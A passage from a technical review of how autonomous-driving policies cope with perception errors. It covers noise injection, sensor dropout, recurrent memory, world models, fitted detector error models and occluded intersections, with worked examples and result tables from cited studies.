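Duan and colleagues also did not train a policy without noise for comparison, so their experiment cannot show whether the training noise made the policy robust or whether this highway task tolerates large errors. They measured reward instead of collisions, and their noise never removed a vehicle from the input.

Errors in speed can have larger consequences than errors in position. *Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy on predictions of where each surrounding vehicle will be over the next few steps, assuming that it keeps its current speed and turning rate. The policy incurs a penalty if the predicted distance to another vehicle falls below a safe limit. An error of 0.5 m in a vehicle's starting position makes its predicted position two seconds later wrong by 0.5 m, while an error of 1 m/s in its speed makes that prediction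 wrong by 2 m. A test that adds noise only to positions misses the effect of speed errors unless the policy calculates speeds from those positions.

### Lidar noise and forecasts of danger

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, used more varied traffic, replaying recordings from Waymo's open dataset in a simulator where the other vehicles could react to the policy. They compared five algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while trying to keep a separate cost below a limit. Each time step in which the car collided or was off the road added 2 to the cost.

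The policy receives 120 simulated lidar distances with a range of 50 m, 12 readings that locate the edges of the drivable area, the car's own state and ten waypoints. Even without noise, it observes the traffic only partly, because these inputs omit the speeds of other vehicles and the policy cannot calculate them from the current frame alone.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained each algorithm with and without an additional input, a forecast of danger. A separate network learns this forecast in three steps:

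1. After each training drive, the computer goes back through the recording and labels every moment with the number of steps until the next collision or departure from the road, up to a maximum of 60.
2. The network learns to predict this number from the observation at that moment. Its output is a set of 30 probabilities, each covering two steps.
3. The policy receives the 30 probabilities together with its usual inputs.

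They then added Gaussian noise to the lidar distances and tested the policies on 500 scenarios at each noise level. The distances are scaled so that 1 is the full range, which makes σ = 0.01 an error of about 0.5 m and σ = 0.1 an error of about 5 m.

The difference was clearest for the constrained policy optimisation (CPO) algorithm. Without the forecast, its average cost rose from about 2 to over 10, even at relatively low noise. With the forecast, it stayed below 3 at every noise level tested. Across the algorithms, the versions with forecasts also earned higher rewards at low to moderate noise, so their lower costs probably do not come just from driving less.

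The forecast had mixed effects when the inputs were exact. On 1,000 Waymo scenarios, it reduced CPO's success rate from 88% to 82% and its route completion from 74% to 60%. It raised the success rate of PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts the weight of the cost during training, from 81% to 90%. On recordings from nuPlan, however, it reduced PPO-Lagrangian's success rate from 72% to 66%. The noise test covered only the Waymo recordings, so it is unclear whether the gain in robustness also depends on the dataset.

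It is also unclear why the forecast helps, since the network calculates it from the same noisy observation and so has no extra information about the road. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that it makes the policy's actions steadier. They compared CPO's actions with and without noise on 100 observations. The forecast reduced the variance of the actions by 3.5 percentage points at σ = 0.01 and by 79.7 points at σ = 0.1. A policy that ignored its observations would also be perfectly steady, so this measure is meaningful only alongside the low cost. Calculating the forecast takes 52 ms on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 m.

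The Gaussian noise that Keswani and Bhattacharyya add is probably easier to handle than rain or fog, which they mention as motivation. If the 120 lidar readings cover a full circle, they are 3° apart, and a car 2 m wide at a distance of 10 m appears in about four of them. Independent errors in those readings partly average out, but a patch of fog could distort all four in the same direction. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they tested only Gaussian noise and that more realistic sensor faults still need testing.

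### Noise and dropped frames in the REINS experiment

*REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports exact collision rates at several noise levels. Its planner, also called REINS, selects from driving rules written by a large language model and predicts the outcome of an action before carrying it out. REINS is not a reinforcement-learned policy, but the strongest planner in the comparison, Plan-R1, is partly trained by reinforcement learning.

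Both planners drove on a simulated highway in 20-second episodes, making five decisions per second. Each input had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5%, 5% or 10% of that input's standard deviation. In a separate test, 5% of frames were missing. The table shows the percentage of episodes with at least one collision.

| Planner | No noise | 2.5% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 5% of frames dropped |
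|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-R1 | 12.83 | 13.71 | 15.42 | 19.87 | 16.50 |
| REINS | 5.67 | 5.92 | 6.51 | 8.14 | 6.88 |

At 10% noise, Plan-R1's collision rate rises by 7 percentage points and REINS's by 2.5. Most of this difference comes from Plan-R1's higher collision rate without noise. Relative to their noise-free rates, the increases are 55% for Plan-R1 and 44% for REINS. Cui and colleagues instead attribute REINS's smaller rise to the safety margins in its rules and to its predictions several steps ahead.

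Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Cui and colleagues list 1,000 episodes for each scenario. If each figure comes from that many, a collision rate of 12.83% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Plan-R1's collision rate rises by less than that at 2.5% noise, but its rise at 10% noise is far too large to be due to chance. Cui and colleagues note that the traffic was deliberately difficult and that even their own planner's collision rates are too high for use on the road.

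The Plan-R1 results describe a policy trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. The original *Plan-R1* (2025) trains a network on expert demonstrations, then adjusts it by reinforcement learning with rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules, and tests it on nuPlan. Cui and colleagues trained their own version on 50,000 episodes from their simulator, had it choose among five actions, such as braking or changing lane, and applied the same 15 driving rules at every step. The table's Plan-R1 results therefore apply to their version in a simple highway simulator, and the original might respond to noise differently.

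Where the noise is added also matters, because some inputs are calculated from several measurements. Time to collision, for example, is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. Cui and colleagues add noise to each input in proportion to its overall spread, so the noise in time to collision has the same typical size at every closing speed. On a real car, the error would come from the measured gap and speeds, and a given speed error would change the time to collision much more when the closing speed is low. With a gap of 25 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, the time to collision is 12.5 s, but an error of 1 m/s in the closing speed changes it to 8.3 s or 25 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the same error only changes it from 2.5 s to 2.3 s or 2.8 s.

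Dropping 5% of frames removes about five of the 100 frames in an episode. If the drops are independent, most of these gaps last only one frame, or 0.2 s. A one-second gap, which requires five dropped frames in a row, would occur about once in 30,000 episodes. A cyclist behind a bus can easily stay hidden for longer, so robustness to dropped frames is weak evidence of robustness to occlusion.

### Why independent noise is an easy test

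Most of these experiments add an independent error to each frame, so averaging over frames reduces the error far more than it would if errors persisted. Averaging ten independent readings reduces the typical error by 68%. If each error is instead 90% of the previous error plus a small new one, errors last about a second at ten readings per second, and averaging ten readings reduces the typical error by only 15%.

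Even a policy without memory benefits when errors are independent, because a car takes time to change speed. Suppose the policy accelerates by an extra 0.5 m/s² for every metre by which it overestimates the gap ahead. If it receives a new, independent error ten times per second, with a standard deviation of 1 m, the extra accelerations largely cancel out, and after three seconds the car's speed is typically wrong by about 0.3 m/s. If the error stays at 1 m throughout, the speed is wrong by 1.5 m/s. Both calculations ignore any later correction by the policy.

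Two tests with the same σ can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. A report of a noise curve should also state the time between decisions and how long an error typically lasts, since a policy that tolerates 5 m errors that change every frame may not tolerate a detector that misplaces the same lorry by 5 m for two seconds.

Independent noise can also be unrealistically harsh. Suppose a policy receives ten frames per second and brakes hard whenever the vehicle ahead appears closer than some limit. If random errors trigger this in 1% of frames, the policy will brake unnecessarily at least once in 87% of 20-second drives. A poor result may therefore come from frame-to-frame jumps that the tracking software on a real car would usually smooth out.

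Gaussian noise on object positions also never deletes a pedestrian from the policy's input or invents a vehicle, however large σ is.

### Noise injection

The most direct remedy is noise injection, which means training the policy with the kind of errors it will face later. At each training step, the simulator adds a random error to the true observation and gives the result to the policy. The policy chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the next state and the reward from the true positions. The learning algorithm stays the same.

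Because many true situations can produce the same noisy observation, the policy learns which action works best on average across them. This usually leads to larger safety margins. Suppose a car has to stop behind a stationary vehicle, with a penalty of 1 for every metre of space it leaves and a penalty of 1,000 for a collision. With exact measurements, it should stop just short of the vehicle. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1 m, and assuming that all true distances were equally likely beforehand, stopping at an apparent distance of g metres has an expected penalty of

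g + 1,000 · Φ(−g)

where Φ(−g) is the probability that the car has already hit the vehicle. The expected penalty is lowest at about 3.5 m, where the probability of a collision is 0.03%. A policy trained on exact distances would aim for an apparent distance close to zero and collide about half the time.

With σ = 2 m, the best apparent distance is about 6.5 m. Noise injection can therefore make driving worse when perception is good, because a policy trained only at σ = 2 m will leave 6.5 m even if its measurements are exact. In dense traffic, it can then miss gaps and make slower progress. If the noise level varies during training, a policy with memory can in principle estimate it from how much successive readings jump, and adjust its margin. A policy that sees only one frame cannot do this unless it also receives an estimate of the measurement error.

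Duan and colleagues observed a similar effect. Their reward for staying in lane was the same anywhere between the markings, but the trained policy still drove close to the centre. They explain that noisy measurements and high speed make it easy for a car near the edge to leave the lane.

The training noise also has to resemble the real errors in more than size. A policy with memory that trains on errors that are independent from one time step to the next learns to average its observations over time, and will rely too much on that average when errors persist.

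### Sensor dropout

Sensor dropout, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2017, prepares a policy for the failure of an entire sensor. During training, it randomly switches off all the inputs from one sensor, for example by setting them to zero, while leaving at least one sensor on. Ordinary dropout instead switches off individual units of a neural network.

Suppose a car has a camera and a lidar. During training, the policy sometimes receives both, sometimes only the camera and sometimes only the lidar. If it relied only on lidar for distances, it would perform badly whenever the lidar was off, so training encourages it to get distances from the camera as well. The same network can then keep driving if either sensor fails.

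Sensor dropout works only if the sensors provide overlapping information. If no other sensor can detect a stationary object at night, switching off the lidar can at best teach the policy to slow down. Dropout also simulates failures that are easy to recognise, such as a lidar that returns only zeros. It is harder to recognise an error when a detector misses one cyclist and reports everything else correctly. Sensor dropout does not train the policy for that case unless the training also removes individual road users from the policy's input.

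### Frame stacking and recurrent memory

In frame stacking, the policy receives several recent observations at once. Four frames of 120 lidar distances, for example, give an input of 480 numbers. The network can then compare frames, estimate speeds and give less weight to a reading that does not fit the others. At ten frames per second, however, four frames cover only 0.3 s. A pedestrian who disappears for longer than that is no longer in the input. Adding more frames extends the memory but makes the network larger and harder to train.

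A recurrent network instead updates a fixed set of numbers at every step. In a simplified form, each number h changes according to

hₜ = (1 − z)hₜ₋₁ + z·oₜ

where oₜ is the new measurement and z, between 0 and 1, determines how much the network trusts it. With z = 0.2, independent measurement errors shrink to a third of their original size. The drawback is delay, since h lags about four frames behind a steadily changing value.

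A fixed filter uses one value of z throughout, whereas a gated recurrent network calculates z from its current input and memory. The network can therefore react quickly when a vehicle brakes and average more when the readings are only noisy. If a frame is missing, it can set z to 0 and keep its last estimate. It learns to do this only if such faults occur in training.

Cui and colleagues varied the number of past steps that REINS's prediction network receives. On the highway with exact inputs, the collision rate was 9.34% with two steps of history, 5.67% with six steps (1.2 s) and 7.98% with ten. They suggest that a short history misses gradual developments, such as prolonged tailgating, while a long one dilutes recent information. The best length could differ with noisy inputs, where a longer history also helps to average out errors. It could also differ for a reinforcement-learned policy,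 since REINS uses the history only to predict what will happen next.

### Learned world models

A learned world model is a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. It keeps an internal summary of the scene and updates it much like the belief in a POMDP, by predicting the next summary and correcting it with the new observation. If the observation is missing, it can continue with the prediction alone. Unlike an exact belief update, it learns from data how the scene changes and does not have to list every possible state.

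The policy can use this summary as its input. In some methods, it also trains on sequences generated by the model, so it needs fewer simulator steps. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's danger forecast is a much more limited version of the same idea, since it predicts only the time until the next safety violation and keeps no memory between frames.

A world model can fill in a short gap in the observations, but its errors grow with time. If it predicts constant speed for a vehicle that is braking at 6 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by 3 m after one second and 12 m after two. A good model's estimated uncertainty would therefore increase as the gap lengthens, and the policy would have to slow down in response.

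Cui and colleagues tested how much REINS benefits from its learned prediction model by replacing that model with the assumption that every vehicle keeps its speed. The collision rate rose from 5.67% to 8.47% on the highway and from 9.08% to 13.45% at an intersection. The inputs were exact, so the comparison shows that better predictions help REINS choose actions, but not whether the model can correct noisy measurements.

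More direct evidence comes from a robot navigation study, *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024), which compared several algorithms in environments with noisy or missing sensor data. DreamerV3, which learns a world model, generally performed better in these environments than the other algorithms, including PPO. Training with sensor faults improved performance when sensors were faulty, but usually worsened it when they were normal. The benchmark does not test road driving, where a policy has to deal with traffic at much higher speeds, so its ranking of algorithms may not carry over.

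The driving experiments in this section do not allow a similar ranking of remedies. Duan and colleagues injected noise but had no policy trained on exact inputs for comparison, Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested only their danger forecast, and Cui and colleagues compared complete planners that differ in many ways. To isolate the effect of each remedy, researchers would have to train the same policy on the same road scenarios with each remedy separately, then test all versions with exact inputs, independent noise and errors lasting several seconds.

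## Experiments with errors modelled on real detectors

A perception error model produces more realistic errors than independent noise does. It takes the simulator's true list of road users and returns the list a particular detector might have produced, with some missing and others in the wrong place. Researchers fit the model to mistakes a real detector made on recorded drives. Like artificial noise, the model needs no rendered images.

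### Fitting a model to a detector

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built such a model from open-source software and nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore. Each drive lasts 20 seconds, and its labels give the true positions of surrounding objects twice per second. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the recorded sensor data.
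2. In each labelled frame, they matched true objects to detected ones up to 10 m away. A true object without a match counted as a miss.
3. They sorted the results by the object's direction (in 30° sectors), its distance (in 10 m steps) and how much of it was visible (in four levels).
4. For each combination of these conditions, c, they estimated how often the detector missed an object and how large its position errors were.

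The probability of a miss depends on the previous frame. If v = 1 means that the detector finds the object and v = 0 that it misses it, then

P(vₜ = l | vₜ₋₁ = k, c) = wₖₗ / (wₖ₀ + wₖ₁)

where wₖₗ is the number of times in the data that state l followed state k under condition c. For example, if 150 out of 200 misses were followed by another miss, the probability of a repeat is 0.75.

If the model's detector finds the object, the model then changes its distance r and direction θ:

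r̃ = εᵣ · r, θ̃ = θ + ε_θ, with (εᵣ, ε_θ) ~ N(μ, Σ)

The mean μ and covariance Σ of this Gaussian distribution also depend on c. A mean of 1.05 for εᵣ would make objects appear 5% too far away on average. Some conditions have little data, so Piazzoni and colleagues smooth the estimates using neighbouring zones.

The model never adds false objects, although their rate could be estimated from detections that match no true object. It also draws a new position error in every frame, so only the average error persists from frame to frame. The matching limit is generous, so a detection 8 m from the true object counts as a large position error instead of a miss and a false object.

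### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the vehicle in ten given consecutive frames is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. If instead a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time, a successful detection must be followed by a miss only 0.53% of the time to keep the overall miss rate at 5%. The probability of missing all ten frames is then 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.9%.

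| With ten frames per second | Independent misses | Repeat probability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 5% | 5% |
| Average length of a gap | 0.11 s | 1 s |
| Gaps of at least ten frames | One in about 34,000 years | About one per minute |

A car closing at 15 m/s on a stationary vehicle needs 22.5 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². If a detection gap begins when the vehicle is 40 m away, 25 m remain after one second and the car can just stop. After two seconds, only 10 m remain and the car hits the vehicle at about 40 km/h. About 14% of the gaps last at least two seconds. Tracking software can bridge some of them by predicting where the vehicle is, but only if the detector has already found it.

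The repeat probability also depends on the time between frames. In this example, a model fitted to labels spaced 0.5 s apart would have a repeat probability of about 0.59. If a simulator then applied that value every 0.1 s, the average gap would shrink from 1 s to 0.25 s, and the test would be much too easy.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested how gaps in detection affect Apollo's driving software, which is not a reinforcement-learned policy. The simulated car followed another vehicle while a hand-made error model hid that vehicle for periods averaging up to 10 s. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. Gap length had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

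Short interruptions were more harmful when a pedestrian crossed the road. In this test, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated them as a new object. When this happened in nearly half of the frames, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

### Why detector accuracy is a poor guide to safety

In their 2023 simulations, Piazzoni and colleagues compared error models for a front camera, a lidar, and a full set of sensors, running each scenario 500 times with each model. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the camera-only car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, while the other two never did. The camera model's position errors were so large that Apollo did not recognise the coming collision. Detection rates alone would not have revealed this problem, because the camera model detected the pedestrian about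 as often as the others.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, explain which errors matter. A planner chooses between actions by comparing their expected utility, so an error affects the choice between actions a and b only through

Σₛ [q(s) − p(s)] · [U(s, a) − U(s, b)]

where p(s) is the true probability of state s, q(s) is the probability that the perception system assigns to it, and U is the utility. In their example, a 2 m wide car approaches a traffic cone that is really 2 to 3 m to the left of its path's centre. The perception system places the cone 0 to 1 m to the left. Hard braking has a utility of −5, hitting the cone −10, and passing it 0. Driving on is therefore better than braking by 5, but it appears worse by 5, so the car brakes for no reason. If the system had instead placed the cone 2 to 3 m to the right, the error in metres would have been larger,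 but the car would have correctly driven on.

Detectors can therefore score well on standard accuracy measures and still cause dangerous driving. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) shows this by searching for errors that keep the perception score high but make the planner break driving rules.

### Stability when detections come and go

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, derive a condition under which a car can follow another vehicle stably despite missed detections. In their model, the detector switches at random between working and missing, and its measurements contain Gaussian noise. The average squared error in the car's distance and speed stays bounded if there is a positive definite matrix P(i) for each state i of the detector such that

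A(i)ᵀP(i) + P(i)A(i) + Σⱼ qᵢⱼP(j) < 0

Here A(i) describes how the error changes under the controller in state i, and qᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from state i to state j.

A version with a single error shows what this means. Suppose that the error shrinks at rate a while the detector works and grows at rate b during a miss. If misses start at rate s and end at rate e, the condition becomes

e/b − s/a > 2

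Let a and b both be 1 per second, and let misses last 0.25 s on average, so that e = 4. If a miss starts every 2 s of working time on average (s = 0.5), the left side is 3.5 and the car is stable. If misses start six times as often (s = 3), the left side is 1 and the condition fails. The detector still works 57% of the time, so the error shrinks on a typical drive, but occasional long runs of misses make the average squared error grow without limit.

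Yan and colleagues used the same switching rates in a simulated cruise-control test. At the lower miss rate, their controller and three alternatives all followed the vehicle ahead. At the higher rate, with the vehicle ahead also varying its speed, only their controller remained stable. The alternatives, including a learning-based controller, caused collisions.

This comparison favours Yan and colleagues' controller because they designed it for known miss rates, which they acknowledge can change with weather, traffic and lighting. In their model, a missed detection also removes only the distance measurement and leaves a noisy measurement of relative speed, whereas a real detector that misses a vehicle may supply neither.

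### EMPERROR

An error model that treats each object separately cannot reproduce errors that affect several objects together, such as wrong headings for a whole row of parked cars. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a neural network that generates all detections at once. Its inputs are the true objects, a map and 128 extra slots that can become false objects. For each true object and each slot, the network draws a set of random numbers, called a latent code, which determines the type of error. A decoder then turns the codes into detected objects with positions, sizes, speeds and confidence scores.

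During training, a second encoder also receives the real detector's output and finds codes that reproduce it. Training penalises differences between the generated and real detections, and between these codes and the ones the network predicts from the scene alone. After training, the network no longer needs the detector's output and can generate many plausible sets of errors for the same scene.

Hanselmann and colleagues checked the model's realism on nuScenes with three camera-based detectors. The mismatch in precision between the model and the real detector was 15% to 32% smaller than for the best simpler model. The results for heading errors were mixed, and a simpler model matched one of the detectors, BEVFormer, more closely.

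They then tested a planner trained to imitate human drivers, with real detections as input. They first gave it the model's most likely errors, then searched for errors that would cause a collision. The search could move each latent code up to three standard deviations from its mean. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision.

| Detector | Real detections | Most likely modelled errors | Worst modelled errors found |
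|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 6.28 |

The results in the first two columns are close, which is further evidence that the model is realistic. BEVFormer has the largest increase, from 3.36% to 6.20%, a relative rise of 85%. The errors typically made the planner accelerate or brake suddenly.

The errors that caused collisions were no larger than DETR3D's usual ones, but the search selected the most harmful combinations, so the 85% increase does not predict what would happen on the road. The test was also open-loop. The planner produced a single three-second path, which Hanselmann and colleagues compared with the recorded movements of other road users. In a closed-loop test, the planner might correct its mistake in the next frame, or the mistake might lead to a worse one. The result shows that an imitation-learned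 planner can be vulnerable even after training on real detections, but it does not show how a reinforcement-learned policy would behave.

### Driving Through Ghosts

*Driving Through Ghosts* (Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of false objects, also used imitation learning, training a policy by behaviour cloning in CARLA. The expert received exact data and drove straight through false objects that appeared in the policy's input. If the input does not indicate how reliable a detection is, the policy can receive the same observation with contradictory instructions to stop and to drive on.

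Their solution was Soft BEV, a probabilistic bird's-eye-view map in which each cell contains the detector's confidence that an object is there. An uncertain detection of a vehicle might have a value of 0.3, and a clear one 0.9. In training, false objects appeared with a probability of 10% and usually had lower confidence than real ones. In the tests, false objects typically lasted two or three frames.

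| Policy and input | Average speed while moving | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map, no false objects | 4.2 m/s | 0% |
| Ordinary map, false objects | 3.2 m/s | 0% |
| Soft BEV, false objects | 4.2 m/s | 5% |

The Soft BEV policy drove at full speed despite the false objects, but it was not clearly safer. The reported success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 runs, so 5% would be two collisions. Bühler and colleagues note the low statistical significance of the collision rates. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the map, because only the Soft BEV policy had trained with false objects.

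Bühler and colleagues also tested both policies with an actual lidar detector running on CARLA's simulated lidar. With a 32-beam lidar, the collision rate was 5% for Soft BEV and 10% for an ordinary map that excluded detections with a confidence below 0.5. With a 64-beam lidar, both rates were 5%. They designed the method for detectors that rarely miss anything, so it does not address long gaps in detection.

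### Evidence for reinforcement-learned policies

Few studies train a reinforcement-learned policy with an error model fitted to a real detector, and this is a serious gap in the evidence. Delavari and colleagues expect the safety of reinforcement-learned driving policies to remain limited until training with noisy perception and several types of sensor becomes standard.

*Privileged to Predicted* (2023) partly addresses the gap by including a real perception network. Its agent, trained with reinforcement learning in the same way as Roach, drives in CARLA using a bird's-eye-view map. When the network's predictions replaced the exact static parts of the map, the driving score fell from 0.778 to 0.729 and route completion from 93% to 84%. The standard deviation of the driving score was about 0.19 over three runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment did not use predictions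 for moving objects, so it shows little about the effect of missed vehicles or pedestrians.

Another experiment did include errors in perceiving moving objects, although its generic error model was not fitted to a particular detector. It trained the same PPO policy on a simulated highway separately with exact data, with independent errors, and with errors that persisted over time. The persistent errors included late detections, vehicles that disappeared for a while, and false objects that lasted for several frames.

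The policy trained on exact data often crashed into the road barrier under persistent errors. It swerved too sharply when a vehicle appeared late or a false one appeared ahead. Training with independent errors helped, but the policy still crashed too often. Training with persistent errors gave the best results under those errors, but the policy made slightly slower progress, probably because it kept larger distances.

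In several short emergency scenarios, the policy trained with independent errors did worse than the one trained on exact data. This is probably because sharp reactions to constantly changing inputs had reduced its reward during training, so it learned to react gently even when it needed to brake hard. Training with unrealistic noise can therefore make a policy less safe.

### When the detector changes

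A common objection to fitted error models is that they go out of date. Hanselmann and colleagues point out that errors are specific to a detector's architecture and trained weights, so even retraining the same detector can change them. A policy adapted to one detector's errors may then rely too much or too little on the new detector.

One response is to refit the error model and retrain the policy after each update. Training on object lists can take little compute, as GIGAFLOW showed, but developers would also have to repeat the safety tests for every new policy.

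The alternative is to train with a range of error models, for example by varying between episodes the miss rate, the length of gaps and the number of false objects. The policy then cannot rely on the error patterns of one detector. In the highway experiment, the policy trained with persistent errors also coped well with independent errors, and avoided collisions slightly better than the policy trained with independent errors. The reverse was not true, which suggests that the range should include persistent errors. Bühler and colleagues found that their imitation-learned policy still completed 90% to 97.5% of runs when they changed the frequency or confidence scores of false objects.

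As with noise injection, training for poor detectors may make the policy too cautious with a good one. Training on a wide range of errors also doesn't guarantee that the policy will work with a new detector whose errors fall outside that range. A direct test would be to fit error models to several detectors, train a policy by reinforcement learning on all but one of the models, and then run it in closed loop with the actual detector whose model was left out.

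## Experiments with road users hidden from view

A better detector would miss fewer cyclists in plain view, but it still could not find one behind a bus. If the policy's input marks areas that are out of sight, the policy can distinguish unseen road from empty road. It can then slow down enough to stop for whatever appears, or move to a position with a better view.

### How fast a car can approach a blind corner

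A car approaching a blind corner has to be able to stop within the distance d that it can see. With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, this means

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

so the highest safe speed is a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t). The table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s².

| Visible distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 15 m | 10.7 m/s (39 km/h) |
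| 8 m | 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) |
| 3 m | 3.7 m/s (13 km/h) |

These speeds are too high if the hidden road user is moving towards the car, because an oncoming cyclist covers part of the visible distance.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a rule-based driver for streets with hidden pedestrians. It is more cautious than most entries in the table, slowing to 4 m/s before its front bumper reaches the parked vehicle. When a pedestrian appears, it reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at up to 8 m/s², so it can stop within 3 m. Slowing from 50 km/h at 2 m/s², passing a 10 m obstacle at 4 m/s and speeding up again at the same rate adds about 5 s to the trip. With such an obstacle every 100 m, the car's average speed would be below 30 km/h.

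At a junction, a car can also improve its view by creeping forward. Suppose the corner of a parked lorry is 4 m to the left of the car's sensor and 4 m ahead of it, and the centre of the lane the car has to cross is another 4 m beyond the corner. The line of sight past the corner then reaches 4 × 8/4 = 8 m along that lane. Creeping forward until the sensor is 1 m short of the corner extends the view to 4 × 5/1 = 20 m, and another half metre extends it to 36 m. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 8 m in 0.6 s, 20 m in 1.4 s and 36 m in 2.6 s, so the last half metre adds more than a second of warning. If the sensor is 2 m behind the front bumper, the bumper is then 1.5 m past the corner of the lorry, but still 1.5 m short of a 2 m wide vehicle in the middle of the lane.

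### Marking what the sensors cannot see

In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) gave their policies a top-down grid. Each cell contained the heading and speed of any car in it and a number showing whether the cell was out of sight. The simulator found the hidden cells by tracing lines of sight and removed any vehicles in them from the input.

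*Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues, 2020) used a more compact input. For each lane that crosses the car's path, the policy receives the distance from the crossing point to the edge of the visible part of the lane, and the speed limit there. These two values describe an imagined vehicle just out of sight, driving at the speed limit. Kamran and colleagues argue that a policy trained on grids can overfit to the intersections it was trained on, whereas distances along lanes mean the same thing at a T-junction and a roundabout.

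*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained at a simulated crosswalk beside an obstacle. The policy's input does not mark hidden areas, and it uses the same constant value for a pedestrian who is hidden as for one who is not there. The policy still learned to slow down before the crosswalk, probably because the car's position was enough to determine when the obstacle blocked the view. A policy trained this way would probably still slow down at that spot if the obstacle were removed, and might not slow down for an obstacle elsewhere.

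None of these studies trained the same policy with and without the marking, so they do not show how much it helps by itself.

### Learning to creep at an intersection

Isele and colleagues trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the return from each available action. The car had to turn left across two lanes while objects 30, 60 or 90 m long blocked its view. Traffic drove at up to 20 m/s and never braked for the car, which had 60 s to complete the turn.

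Isele and colleagues compared policies with three different sets of actions. One policy could only wait or go, a second could also creep forward, and a third could speed up, slow down or hold its speed at any time. The baseline was a hand-written rule that creeps forward and then goes if every visible vehicle is far enough away in time. They set the rule's threshold to the lowest value that avoided all collisions, so its collision rate of zero partly reflects this choice. Each cell of the table shows the collision rate and the average time of successful turns.

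| Driver | 30 m object | 60 m object | 90 m object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with creeping | 0%, 28.6 s | 0%, 28.9 s | 0%, 28.7 s |
| DQN, wait or go | 29.2%, 12.0 s | 36.7%, 21.3 s | 27.9%, 30.8 s |
| DQN, wait, creep or go | 7.1%, 11.7 s | 7.1%, 16.0 s | 3.7%, 16.0 s |
| DQN, free choice of acceleration | 7.3%, 9.6 s | 11.1%, 9.9 s | 13.8%, 10.3 s |

The wait-or-go policy could not improve its view. With the 90 m object, it also ran out of time in 46% of runs. In an earlier test of a left turn across two lanes with nothing blocking the view, a wait-or-go policy collided in only 0.01% of runs. However, that test also had half as much traffic, and the other cars could brake.

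The creeping policy was much faster than the rule and almost never ran out of time, while the rule ran out in 12% to 17% of runs. However, colliding in 4% to 7% of turns is far too often for a real car, even allowing for traffic that never brakes.

The reward helps explain these collisions. In the tests without occlusion, Isele and colleagues gave +1 for a completed turn, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 s. If they kept this reward for the tests with occlusion, the rule's extra 13 s at 60 m would reduce the total reward by about 0.65. A collision instead of a completed turn would reduce it by 11, so a policy that saved 13 s would earn more on average even if its collision risk were almost 6 percentage points higher. A larger collision penalty would probably have produced a slower and safer policy.

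### Penalising risk as well as collisions

A policy that receives a penalty only for collisions gets the full reward for a narrow escape. Kamran and colleagues therefore score the risk at every step. Their policy chooses twice per second between stopping, driving at 1 m/s and driving at 5 m/s, and receives

R = 0.8 · R_risk + 0.2 · v/5

The car is safe from another vehicle if it can still stop before the area where their paths cross, or if it will leave that area before the other vehicle arrives. Each condition has a score from −1 (unsafe) to 0 (fully safe). For the second condition, a time gap g between 0.1 s and 3 s has a score of −((3 − g)/2.9)². R_risk takes the better of the two scores for each vehicle, then the worst of these across all vehicles.

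Suppose the car can no longer stop and will clear the crossing 1 s before another vehicle arrives. The risk score is −0.48, so driving at 5 m/s gives a total of −0.18 even though nobody is hurt. Creeping at 1 m/s while the car can still stop before the line gives 0.04 and standing still gives 0, so creeping is the best of these options at that moment. With a 2 s gap, driving at 5 m/s gives about 0.1 and is the better choice.

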